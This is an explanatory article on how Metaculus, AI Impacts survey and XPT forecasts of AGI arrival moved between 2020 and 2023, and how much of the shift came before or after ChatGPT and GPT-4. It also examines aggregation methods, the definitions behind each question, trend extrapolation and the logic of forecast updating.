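# How forecasts of artificial general intelligence changed around the release of GPT-4

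## GPT-4 and the forecasts made before and after it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks at human level. Researchers and hobbyist forecasters have for years predicted when it will arrive, and between early 2022 and late 2023 many of the predicted dates moved earlier, some by a few years and some by decades. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in the middle of that period, but much of the movement on the forecasting site Metaculus came before the public could use the model. Judging GPT-4's effect therefore requires knowing who made each forecast and when.

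### The model and the order of events

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to insideHPC's *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023). The model takes in text and images and produces text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document, then adjusted it to make its answers more factual and better behaved. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI called the model "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". It still made up facts and made simple reasoning errors, generally knew nothing of events after September 2021, and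 did not learn from experience. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got access under a usage cap, while developers joined a waitlist.

In the announcement, OpenAI also said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, the error measure that training reduces, by extrapolating from models trained with 10,000 times less computing power. Loss does not directly measure exam performance, and the company conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict. It had also spent six months adjusting the model before release, which suggests that a version existed by about September 2022. A few insiders may therefore have known of GPT-4 well before March 2023, though most forecasters could not have.

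Two other sets of forecasts have fixed dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two rounds of a survey that the research group AI Impacts sent to authors at leading AI venues. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Put in order with the two product releases, the dates run as follows:

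- **12 June to 3 August 2022:** AI researchers answer the 2022 survey.
- **31 October 2022:** XPT participants stop updating their forecasts.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI announces GPT-4.
- **5 to 24 October 2023:** AI researchers answer the 2023 survey.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the fourteen months between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues point out that this period also included two widely publicized open letters on AI safety and a wave of government interest in regulation. A change between the surveys could reflect any of these. The XPT's forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT appeared. Participants filled in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, but this also ended before GPT-4's release, so the XPT has no matching forecasts from after it.

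Only Metaculus has a running record through the whole period. Its median date for AGI moved from 2058 in March 2022 to 2040 in July 2022, before any of the releases on the list, according to Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023).

### What a median date means

A date such as 2040 is shorthand for a probability distribution over possible years, since a forecaster who thinks carefully about AGI seldom has a single year in mind. Metaculus has accepted forecasts as distributions since the end of 2016. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) explains that forecasters can draw a narrow distribution if they are fairly sure of the date, or a wide one if they are unsure.

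The easiest way to read such a forecast is to add the probability up from left to right. For any year *t*, let F(*t*) be the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of *t*. F can only stay level or rise, since an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. Here is an invented forecaster, writing in 2022:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% |
| 2028 | 10% |
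| 2030 | 16% |
| 2035 | 35% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2050 | 68% |
| 2060 | 78% |
| 2080 | 90% |
| 2100 | 94% |

The right-hand column reaches 10% at 2028, 50% (the median) at 2040, and 90% at 2080. The last 6% covers arrival after 2100 and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

This forecaster's headline date for AGI is 2040, but the forecaster also gives a 16% chance that it arrives by 2030 and a 35% chance that it arrives by 2035.

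The curve is also lopsided, with its 10% point 12 years before the median and its 90% point 40 years after. This is normal for such forecasts, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but there is no limit on how late it could arrive. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran mostly in 2019, the average respondent gave a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2105, according to Our World in Data.

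A median does not determine the rest of the curve. A second forecaster might share the 2040 median but be confident that the work will take 15 to 20 years, and so put only 1% on arrival by 2030. Similarly, a change in the median does not show how the rest of the curve changed. Suppose the first forecaster decides that the very late dates were too pessimistic and moves 15 percentage points from the years after 2040 to 2031–2035. The chance of arrival by the end of 2035 rises from 35% to 50%, so the median moves five years earlier, but the chance by 2030 stays at 16%.

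Forecasts should also change as time passes. If 2030 ends without AGI, the first forecaster must discard the 16% probability assigned to the years up to then and rescale the rest. With no other news, this moves the median to about 2044. A forecaster who learns nothing else should therefore move the median gradually later, so keeping it unchanged for several years implies some shift toward expecting AGI earlier.

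### Three ways of collecting forecasts

Metaculus is a website, started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, where anyone can make forecasts. Users enter probabilities directly instead of placing bets. For questions about dates, they use sliders to shape a probability curve, which can combine up to five humps. They can change their forecasts at any time until the question closes. Most users are not AI specialists, and Our World in Data describes them as people who put their energy into making good forecasts.

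The number people quote from Metaculus is the Community Prediction. To calculate it, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*-th a weight proportional to e^√n. It then combines the weighted forecasts into one community distribution, with a median and quartiles.

The weights fall off steeply as forecasts get older. In November 2022 the main AGI question had about 315 forecasters. The newest 18 forecasts held roughly two fifths of the total weight, while the older half, more than 150 forecasts, held less than 1%. The site's rule of thumb is that about √N new or revised forecasts are enough to shift the Community Prediction substantially on a question with N forecasters, which here means about 18. This weighting lets the Community Prediction respond to news within days, but it also means that recent forecasters largely determine it,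 and they may differ from the full group.

Forecasts on Metaculus remain in the aggregate when their owners stop updating them, but lose weight as newer ones arrive. Users can press a button to resubmit an unchanged forecast so that it counts as recent, and Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* presents this as a way to improve the aggregate. Under the site's current default settings, a forecast also lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless its owner renews it. Until November 2024, Metaculus also maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better track records.

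Metaculus scores its forecasters, and its *Scores FAQ* explains why they do best on average by entering the probability they actually believe. The scores are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects 28 points on average from entering 80%, and only 21 from exaggerating to 90%. The points that the site used until late 2023 also rewarded honest forecasts. For AGI, the incentive is probably weak, because nobody learns the outcome until the question resolves, which may take decades.

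In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, each respondent answers once, is not scored and cannot revise their answer. Respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three points using the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and can have a long right tail. They then average the curves, weighting all respondents equally regardless of when they answered, and find the year in which the average crosses 50%. Each survey records opinion at one time, so a change between 2022 and 2023 is a difference between two samples, of 738 and 2,778 people respectively.

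The XPT had far fewer participants, 169, but required more effort from each. They were a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over four months and four stages, they made forecasts, working partly in teams, and wrote out their reasons. Hadshar reports that the organizers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written reasoning. For questions about the distant future they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting the forecasts of other skilled forecasters. This avoids the long wait for an outcome, but it rewards agreement with a group whose accuracy on forecasts decades ahead nobody has measured.

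### AGI, HLMI and FAOL are different events

There is no standard test for AGI, so each group of forecasters has had to work from a particular definition. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* summarizes two AGI questions on Metaculus, both of which require one unified system to have all the listed abilities. The easier one, the weak AGI question, requires the system to pass a short list of tests, including the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The strong AGI question adds robotic skills, expertise across many fields and a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which a human questioner tries to expose the machine.

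The AI Impacts survey contains neither question. Most respondents instead gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to judge what is feasible regardless of adoption, ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

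HLMI differs from the Metaculus questions in more than difficulty. It has a cost condition, so a system that costs more to run than a human worker would not count, however capable it was. It also covers every task, including surgery and house wiring, while the Metaculus questions have a fixed list. But it does not require a single system, so a large collection of specialized machines would qualify. Someone could consistently expect the strong AGI question to resolve years before HLMI is reached, and the reverse order is at least conceivable.

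A smaller group of respondents gave dates for the full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI, even though the two events seem nearly the same. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks ought to be able to do all jobs. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much. Respondents may have thought the two events were less closely linked than they seem to be, or the surrounding questions may have influenced their answers. Those in the FAOL group first dated the automation of particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and did not see the instruction about science continuing undisturbed.

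Hadshar considers the XPT definition of AGI harder to meet than Metaculus's weak definition and easier than its strong one. The choice of definition makes a large difference to the forecasts. On 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI.

Dates for these events therefore do not form a single trend. The 2022 survey put HLMI at 2060, and in spring 2023 The Decoder reported a Metaculus median of 2031 for strong AGI. The 29-year difference is not a revision by any group of forecasters, because the two dates come from different groups and refer to different events.

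## How Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved from 2020 to 2023

The median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 in spring 2023. It first fell to 2032 within months, then climbed back to 2047 over the following year. Around April 2022, almost a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4, it dropped by about ten years in a few weeks. The median for strong AGI also fell steeply in spring 2022, and fell again after ChatGPT came out.

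### What each question requires

Metaculus opened the weak question in January 2020. Forecasters estimate when someone will publicly announce a single AI system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, quoted the list in March 2023 under a short post by Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The system has to:

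- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a prize for chatbots that human judges mistake for people;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous word such as "it" whose meaning depends on everyday knowledge;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the SAT math section (a score of 600 in 2016), working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
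- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The strong question opened on 23 August 2020, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Its criteria also appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market site. Here the system has to:

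- pass the two-hour adversarial Turing test, with text, images and audio allowed;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions once it has suitable robotic hardware;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with a single answer to each.

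The Decoder describes the robotic test as assembling a car, which sounds much harder than building a model kit. The two lists share only the Turing test, and the strong version of it is much stricter. The extra rules help because there is no agreed standard for passing. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* reports that even ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, sometimes mimicked a person convincingly.

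Under the strong question, a system counts as unified if it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. A bundle of specialized programs does not qualify. The question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. In each case, the date that counts is when the system and its abilities were first publicly described. Leong points out that the forecasts therefore estimate when such a system will become publicly known, and that a company could have one earlier.

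Several forum users doubted that these tests amount to AGI. In an April 2022 comment on Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, Ryan Carey wrote that AI had almost solved the four weak tasks, and that a system able to do all four still could not automate all human work. The weak date therefore depends partly on whether any developer chooses to build one system that both handles language and plays an old video game. The strong date depends partly on robotics, and GPT-4 produces only text.

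### The record of medians

Most of the readings below come from people who happened to write down the Metaculus forecast. The Decoder's article has the most widely spaced readings, comparing the medians at the time of writing with those of "about a year ago". Its text is undated, so the readings have to be dated from other evidence.

The Decoder's article mentions Microsoft researchers' remark about a glimpse of AGI in GPT-4, so it came out after GPT-4's announcement on 14 March 2023. Forum users were discussing the remark by 25 March. The Lifeboat Foundation's blog reposted the article on 18 July 2023. The article lists the median forecast for weak AGI "a year ago" as October 2042, but that median had already dropped to 2036 by 12 April 2022 and was 2029 by July 2022. If "a year ago" is roughly right, The Decoder published the article in late March or April 2023.

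Most of the other readings for 2022 come from blogs and forums. The blogger Scott Alexander reported one in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The New Savanna blog cited that report in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), and its author added new readings until December. A commenter on Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) gave medians and quartiles for both questions.

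| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | Comment under Leong's 2022 post |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Comment under Leong's 2022 post |
| March 2022 | | 2058 | Our World in Data |
| About a year before The Decoder's article | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong's 2022 post |
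| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | Comment under Gaensbauer's post |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | 2040 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?*; Our World in Data |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
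| 24 March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 | Leong's 2023 post |
| Probably late March or April 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

The dates for 24 March 2023 are converted from Leong's statement that weak AGI was "a little over two years" away and strong AGI about ten. The last two rows may be only days or weeks apart, yet the last row has a later date for weak AGI and an earlier one for strong AGI. Rounding and ordinary fluctuation may both contribute to this, so differences of a year or so between neighboring rows mean little.

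Only about 20 people had forecast on the weak question in early 2020, compared with 747 when The Decoder wrote about it. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives the starting forecast as 2055, while The Decoder gives 2050. He says the forecast fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that preceded GPT-4, and then rose by about 15 years "for approximately no reason".

Greg Colbourn, a commenter on Leong's 2022 post, asked whether the median had risen because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, and had then fallen because forecasters saw PaLM, a large language model that Google described in April 2022, as its equivalent. If his guess was right, the expected arrival of GPT-4 was affecting the forecasts well before the model was released.

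The weak median fell quickly in April 2022. When the New Savanna blogger checked at about 2 p.m. on 19 April, it was November 2032. It was 14 June 2032 by 4:42 p.m. and 6 February 2032 by 5:34 the next morning, a fall of nine months in under sixteen hours. The fall then slowed, and the median reached 30 January 2032 on 21 April. By 19 June it had fallen another three years, and over the next two weeks it rose by about ten weeks.

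In his April post, Alexander connected the drop with PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and Chinchilla, a model whose paper suggested that developers had been training models inefficiently. This explanation did not satisfy him, because none of the three seemed to him a bigger advance than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, yet forecasters had cut the expected wait from about 20 years to about 10. He also considered an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them hold it. Many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong, a forum where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a very pessimistic post about AI risk.

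The group of forecasters was also changing. A commenter on Leong's 2022 post noted that the number of people forecasting on the weak question had grown by about 25% in a month, from 284 to 354 on 12 April. He asked how much of the drop came from forecasters changing their minds and how much from newcomers who already expected AGI sooner. It is impossible to tell from the medians alone.

These moves were large but lay within the range that forecasters thought plausible. On 20 April 2022, after most of the April drop, the middle half of the distribution ran from 2026 to 2044 for weak AGI and from 2032 to 2067 for strong AGI. A year later, the median for strong AGI was October 2031, slightly earlier than the date by which forecasters had given it a 25% chance of arriving. The median for weak AGI was January 2026, which had also reached the earlier quartile of its April 2022 distribution.

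### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

The reading of 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, divides the fall in the median forecasts into two parts. The Decoder reported both the starting medians, which were a year old, and the end medians, which were current when it published.

The median forecast for weak AGI moved 16¾ years earlier, from October 2042 to January 2026. On 31 October 2022, it was 2028. Hadshar gives only the year, so the median had moved by between 13 years 10 months and 14 years 9 months by then, or 83% to 88% of the total. The remaining two to three years of the shift came after October 2022.

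The median forecast for strong AGI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, a fall of about 25¾ years. About two thirds of that fall (16½ to 17½ years, or 64% to 68%) had happened by 31 October 2022, when the median was 2040. The median then fell another eight or nine years in five or six months, a large change for such a short period.

This calculation counts all of November 2022 as "after" ChatGPT's release, although ChatGPT came out on the last day of the month. For weak AGI, a later reading helps a little. On 9 December, nine days after the release, the median was 30 October 2027, and it moved by a net of less than two years between then and The Decoder's article. There is no comparable December reading for strong AGI.

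Separating the effect of GPT-4 from that of ChatGPT is harder still. There are no readings between 9 December and 24 March for weak AGI, or between 31 October and 24 March for strong AGI, and GPT-4 had been public for only the last ten days of those intervals. The strong AGI median fell about seven years between October and 24 March, but these readings cannot show whether it fell in December, in February or in the week after GPT-4's announcement. They do give a rough upper limit on the effect of GPT-4's public release. If the release caused all the net movement after October 2022, it would account for at most three years of the fall in the weak AGI forecast and a little over nine years of the fall in the strong AGI forecast.

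The shares also depend on where the calculation begins. From the high of 2047 in October 2021, the weak median fell about 21 years, roughly nine tenths of it before ChatGPT. From the low of 2032 in August 2020, the net fall to January 2026 was about six and a half years, about four of them before ChatGPT. The large share before ChatGPT for weak AGI comes partly from starting near a peak, since forecasters in early 2022 were reversing an earlier rise as well as responding to news.

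Counting in calendar years also gives a lot of weight to changes between distant dates. A move from 2057 to 2050 is as long as a move from 2033 to 2026, but the second matters far more to anyone making plans. Another way to measure the change is by the wait, meaning the time from the reading to the median date:

| Wait until the median date | Early April 2022 | 31 October 2022 | About April 2023 |
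|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | about 20 years | 5 to 6 years | under 3 years |
| Strong AGI | about 35 years | 17 to 18 years | about 8½ years |

Measured this way, the forecast wait for strong AGI halved before ChatGPT and halved again afterwards. For weak AGI, the wait fell by about 70 to 75% in the first period and by about half in the second. The second period lasted about five months, so a few months of the reduction reflect only the passage of time. Most of the fall in years came before ChatGPT, but the later movement was not negligible, especially for strong AGI.

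Alexander writes that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected the weak question very much, which fits the figures in calendar years. He also says that the two questions have more or less moved together, and takes this as a sign that forecasters were responding to AI progress in general rather than to the particular tests. The medians did move together in spring 2022, when both dropped by at least ten years. They did so less in later months, and the gap between them shrank from about 12 years in October 2022 to less than six in The Decoder's article. Forecasters moved their dates for the question with the model car and the programming problems closer to their dates for the weak question, which has the SAT and the video game, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no robotic abilities.

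### When the turn began

In March 2023, commenters on the LessWrong copy of Leong's 2023 post discussed the timing of the earlier drop. One of them, Gabe M, posted a plot of the strong median over time. Another, gwern, said the predicted date had moved later throughout 2021, then suddenly reversed and moved earlier through 2022 and into 2023. He put the turning point at about December 2021.

That date puzzled him. Researchers had produced plenty of evidence during 2021 that larger models worked better, so the rise was already odd. The obvious causes of a reversal were Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2, Flamingo (a DeepMind model that handles images and text) and Gato (a DeepMind model that plays Atari games, chats and controls a robot arm). All of them appeared in or after February 2022, so none could have started the reversal if it really came in December.

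A third commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to place the break in a particular month, since some predictions made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made at the end of 2021. He suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, could explain the earlier date, because it began to attract attention around then. He also proposed reading the plot differently, as a slow rise, one steep drop in early 2022, and then a noisy line that was roughly flat or gently falling.

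The dated readings support parts of both accounts. The strong median fell from 2058 in March 2022 to 2045 by 20 April, so most of its first drop took place within a few weeks, late enough for Chinchilla and PaLM to have been possible causes. It then stayed at 2040 from July to the end of October, which fits the flat-line account. But by 24 March 2023 it had fallen to about 2033, which is hard to reconcile with that account. The weak median fell from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 before the April drop, so forecasts on that question may have begun to shift slightly earlier. With so few readings over the winter, that five-year change could also be noise.

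### Drawing a straight line through the forecasts

Gabe M plotted the predicted year of strong AGI against the date of the forecast and fitted a straight line to the whole series. On that line, the predicted year came 5.5 years earlier for each year that passed. He then drew a second line where the predicted year equals the date of the forecast. The two lines crossed at 2025.77, or 9 October 2025. If the trend continued, the community would on that date be predicting AGI for the same day.

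When gwern pointed out the upside-down V, Gabe M repeated the calculation using only forecasts from 2022 onward. This gave a slope of 16 years per year, and the lines crossed on October 31, 2023, which was about seven months away and almost two years earlier than with the full series. Downloading the data again also changed the result, because his first attempt at the full series had given a slope of 6.5 and a crossing at 2025.44, four months earlier than after the new download.

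The first line fits poorly on 24 March 2023, the date of Leong's post, where the fit matters most. The line falls by 5.5 years per year and reaches its crossing point about 2.5 years after that date, so on that day it was about 14 years above the crossing, at roughly 2040. The actual median was about 2033, so the line was about seven years too high even before anyone extended it. Its single slope averages the rise of 2021 with the fall that followed, so it doesn't fit either period.

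The steeper line fits better, giving about 2040 for 31 October 2022 and mid-2033 for 24 March 2023, both close to the real medians. But it also implies that the median fell by about five years between July and October 2022, when in fact it did not move.

Even a straight line that fitted the medians perfectly would fail as a forecast of AGI, because the trend cannot continue until the median meets the current date. While a question is open, all of the probability lies on future dates, so the median does too. The median can reach the present only if forecasters become sure that the event is happening now, so a falling median has to bend away from the line before that point. A curve in which the wait halves about every six months would fit the readings for strong AGI at least as well. The wait on that curve falls from 35 years to 17, then 8½, then about 4, but never reaches zero, so the curve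 gives no crossing date. It is no better as a prediction. As dsj remarked, the choice of model can settle the conclusion in advance.

Treating past revisions as a guide to future ones is also a problem, because a forecaster with good reason to think that next year's evidence will bring the date down to 2025 should already be forecasting something close to 2025. The slope shows how people changed their minds in response to particular news and arguments, and extending the line means assuming that equally persuasive news will keep arriving at the same rate. The plot does not measure how close any system had come to passing the tests.

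People were also extending Metaculus trends before ChatGPT. Return's *When will a human level AI be built?* (2022), written for the magazine's fall edition, took the median forecast for weak AGI, then 2028, and extended its trend until the line "reaches 2025 by 2025". The article called the method "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting" and warned that no trend should be expected to stay straight. It also described the median as having consistently moved downward, but the median moved 15 years later between August 2020 and October 2021, and extending that trend would have pushed the forecast further away every year.

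No system had met the strong AGI question's criteria by October 31, 2023. A later Metaculus listing showed both questions still open, with median forecasts of September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for strong AGI.

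## What a change in the Metaculus median can and cannot show

A falling median can mean that forecasters have learned something that makes them expect AGI sooner, as some surely did in 2022 and 2023. But the Community Prediction also moves when different people start answering, when people return to a question they had neglected, and when forecasters change their minds about what the tests require.

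### New forecasters and old forecasts

The Decoder counted 747 people forecasting on the weak question. Their median could differ greatly from that of the first 20 or so, even if none of those 20 changed their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a LessWrong post, follows named individuals because a shift in an aggregate "might come entirely from a change in who is forecasting".

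Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers influence the median more than their share of forecasters would imply. The weak question gained 70 forecasters in the month before 12 April 2022, and the newest 70 of its 354 forecasts held about seven eighths of the total weight. If all 70 newcomers forecast after everyone else's latest revision, they could have set the median almost alone. Some of the other 284 forecasters probably revised that month too, which would lower the newcomers' share, so seven eighths is the most they could have held. That maximum is high enough that the arrival of new forecasters could explain most of the April drop.

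The effect of newcomers on the median also depends on who they were. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that Metaculus's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI. People who find the question through an alarming forum post may well forecast early dates. But newcomers could also be machine learning researchers who know more than the existing forecasters. The median would then become better informed even if no forecaster had learned anything.

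Unrevised forecasts cause a different problem. The weighting depends on the order in which forecasts were made, not on their age in days. It removes most of the influence of unrevised forecasts when a question attracts many new ones, but on a quiet question even the newest forecast may be months old. With only 20 forecasts, as in early 2020, the older half still has about 18% of the weight.

A flat stretch, such as when the strong median stayed at 2040 from July to October 2022, could mean that forecasters followed the news and didn't change their minds, or that few of them revisited the question. A sudden fall could be a delayed response. Someone who last forecast in 2020 and came back in April 2022 would account for two years of news in a single update, and the change would look like a reaction to that month's models. Such delays could explain why evidence from 2021 that larger models worked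 better had little immediate effect, but not why the median rose that year.

### How forecasters read the criteria

A forecaster can also change the date without changing any belief about what AI will be able to do. The XPT asked about a system with four abilities, including learning *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar quotes one participating team that thought probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly those four abilities. The team expected them to come as by-products of a more capable system, and even then, proving that the system could win an old video game might not be a priority. Another team Hadshar quotes worried that researchers would choose a different game.

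Suppose a Metaculus forecaster held this view in 2021 and later decided that someone would run the tests on any sufficiently general model. Their forecast date might move years earlier even if they had learned nothing about AI's abilities. Whether anyone attempts a task or reports the result has affected real questions. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research group Rethink Priorities, found cases where performance stalled because apparently nobody had tried the task. On another question, a system met the technical requirements, but nobody submitted the result to a journal, as the question required.

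80,000 Hours considers the strong question's definition too strict in one way, because robotics lags behind other abilities, and too loose in another, because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights. Forecasters answering this question may also give different dates depending on whether they are thinking about AGI in general or the model car requirement.

In 2023, a commenter under the LessWrong copy of Leong's post noticed an apparent contradiction with a third Metaculus question, on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. By Leong's dates, strong AGI would arrive nearly eight years after weak AGI, but the forecast time from weak AGI to superintelligence was shorter. Someone replied that the criteria differed. The commenter answered that the criteria still implied superintelligence should take at least as long as the gap between the other two forecasts.

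That is true of any single course of events in which superintelligence cannot come before strong AGI, but it need not be true of medians. Take a forecaster who considers three scenarios equally likely and, for simplicity, expects strong AGI and superintelligence in the same year:

| Weak AGI | Strong AGI and superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
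| 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |

The forecaster's medians for weak and strong AGI are 2028 and 2032, four years apart, but their median for the gap between the two is one year. These forecasts are consistent, even though the medians show the pattern the commenter objected to.

The mismatch persisted in the second half of 2026. A Metaculus listing showed a median of 28.1 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, while the medians for weak and strong AGI were about 38 months apart. The middle half of the superintelligence forecast ran from 8 to 117 months, so a mismatch of about ten months is small by comparison. Only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for weak AGI and 1,900 for strong AGI, so differences between the groups of forecasters could also contribute.

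### Data that would separate the explanations

A time-stamped record of every individual forecast would resolve much of this uncertainty. The simplest way to test whether new forecasters caused the median to fall is to take only the people who forecast in both March 2022 and March 2023 and give them equal weight on each date. If their median fell as far as the published one, newcomers did not cause the fall. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey begun in 2025, allows this kind of comparison. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares LEAP's first and eighth waves using only people who completed both.

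The same record would show how long each person had gone without revising. If most of the April 2022 drop came from people returning after a year or more, its timing would be weak evidence that the month's news caused it. Changes in how people read the criteria are harder to detect because the dates don't reveal them. Metaculus would need to collect separate forecasts for each test or ask forecasters what they thought would count. If the dates for the Turing test and the video game did not change while the date for one system doing everything moved earlier, a new reading of the question would be a likely explanation.

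The closest public substitute is *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which includes only people who gave at least two dated forecasts with some measure of uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier, so some people did change their minds. But the author groups together all forecasts from 2023 or before, so the data can't be used to test the 2022 drop. The author also had to estimate some of the uncertainty ranges and treat rather different definitions of AGI as equivalent.

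### When a forecast should already have moved

Another commenter under Leong's post disagreed with a common objection to the 2023 revisions, "if you are going to update update all the way". People who make this objection say insiders had used models like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 years earlier and knew AGI was possible, so others should have expected these releases and moved their dates beforehand. The commenter argued that most people could not tell a working system from an overhyped one until they had tried it.

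The objection rests on a rule of probability. A forecaster's present probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 35% chance, but is sure they will say 45% after seeing GPT-4, should say 45% now.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to fears of an AI catastrophe and explains that although the average expected change must be zero, one direction can still be more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance and thinks the next model has an 80% chance of being impressive. An impressive model would raise the forecast to 55%, while a disappointing one would lower it to 30%. The average is still 50%, but the forecast has an 80% chance of rising.

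Carlsmith also writes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. In April 2022 the Metaculus community gave strong AGI about a 25% chance of arriving by 2032, and a year later it gave slightly over 50%. A single rational forecaster could have thought this rise at most 50% likely beforehand. But the community's membership changes, so this limit does not strictly apply to it.

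The median date does not follow the same rule. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2022 thinks that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already, and during 2022 learns only whether it arrived.

| | Start of 2022 | 2022 passes without AGI (95% likely) | AGI arrives in 2022 (5% likely) | Average of the two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 | 51.2% | 48.7% | 100% | 51.2% |
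| Median date | 2035 | 2036 | 2022 | 2035.3 |
| Mean date | 2041 | 2042 | 2022 | 2041 |

This forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 will probably fall, but its average over the possible outcomes stays the same, as does the average of the mean arrival date. The median date moves later even on average. While the question remains open, people see only the outcome in which AGI has not arrived, so this forecaster's median will drift a year later every year.

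How fast the median moves later as years pass without AGI depends on how the forecast spreads probability over arrival dates. A 2011 comment on *An inflection point for probability estimates* considers someone who in 2000 gave AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, with every year equally likely. After 11 years without AI, the chance of AI by 2100 is still about 89%, and it falls below half only near the end of the century. On the same assumptions, the median moves from 2055 to 2061 in those 11 years, or about half a year per year. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* similarly corrects for AGI not having been developed by the end of 2020.

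The "update all the way" argument is therefore a valid criticism of someone who expected, on average, to raise their probability that AGI would arrive by 2035 and had not yet done so. It does not show that a median should have been lower from the start just because it later fell.

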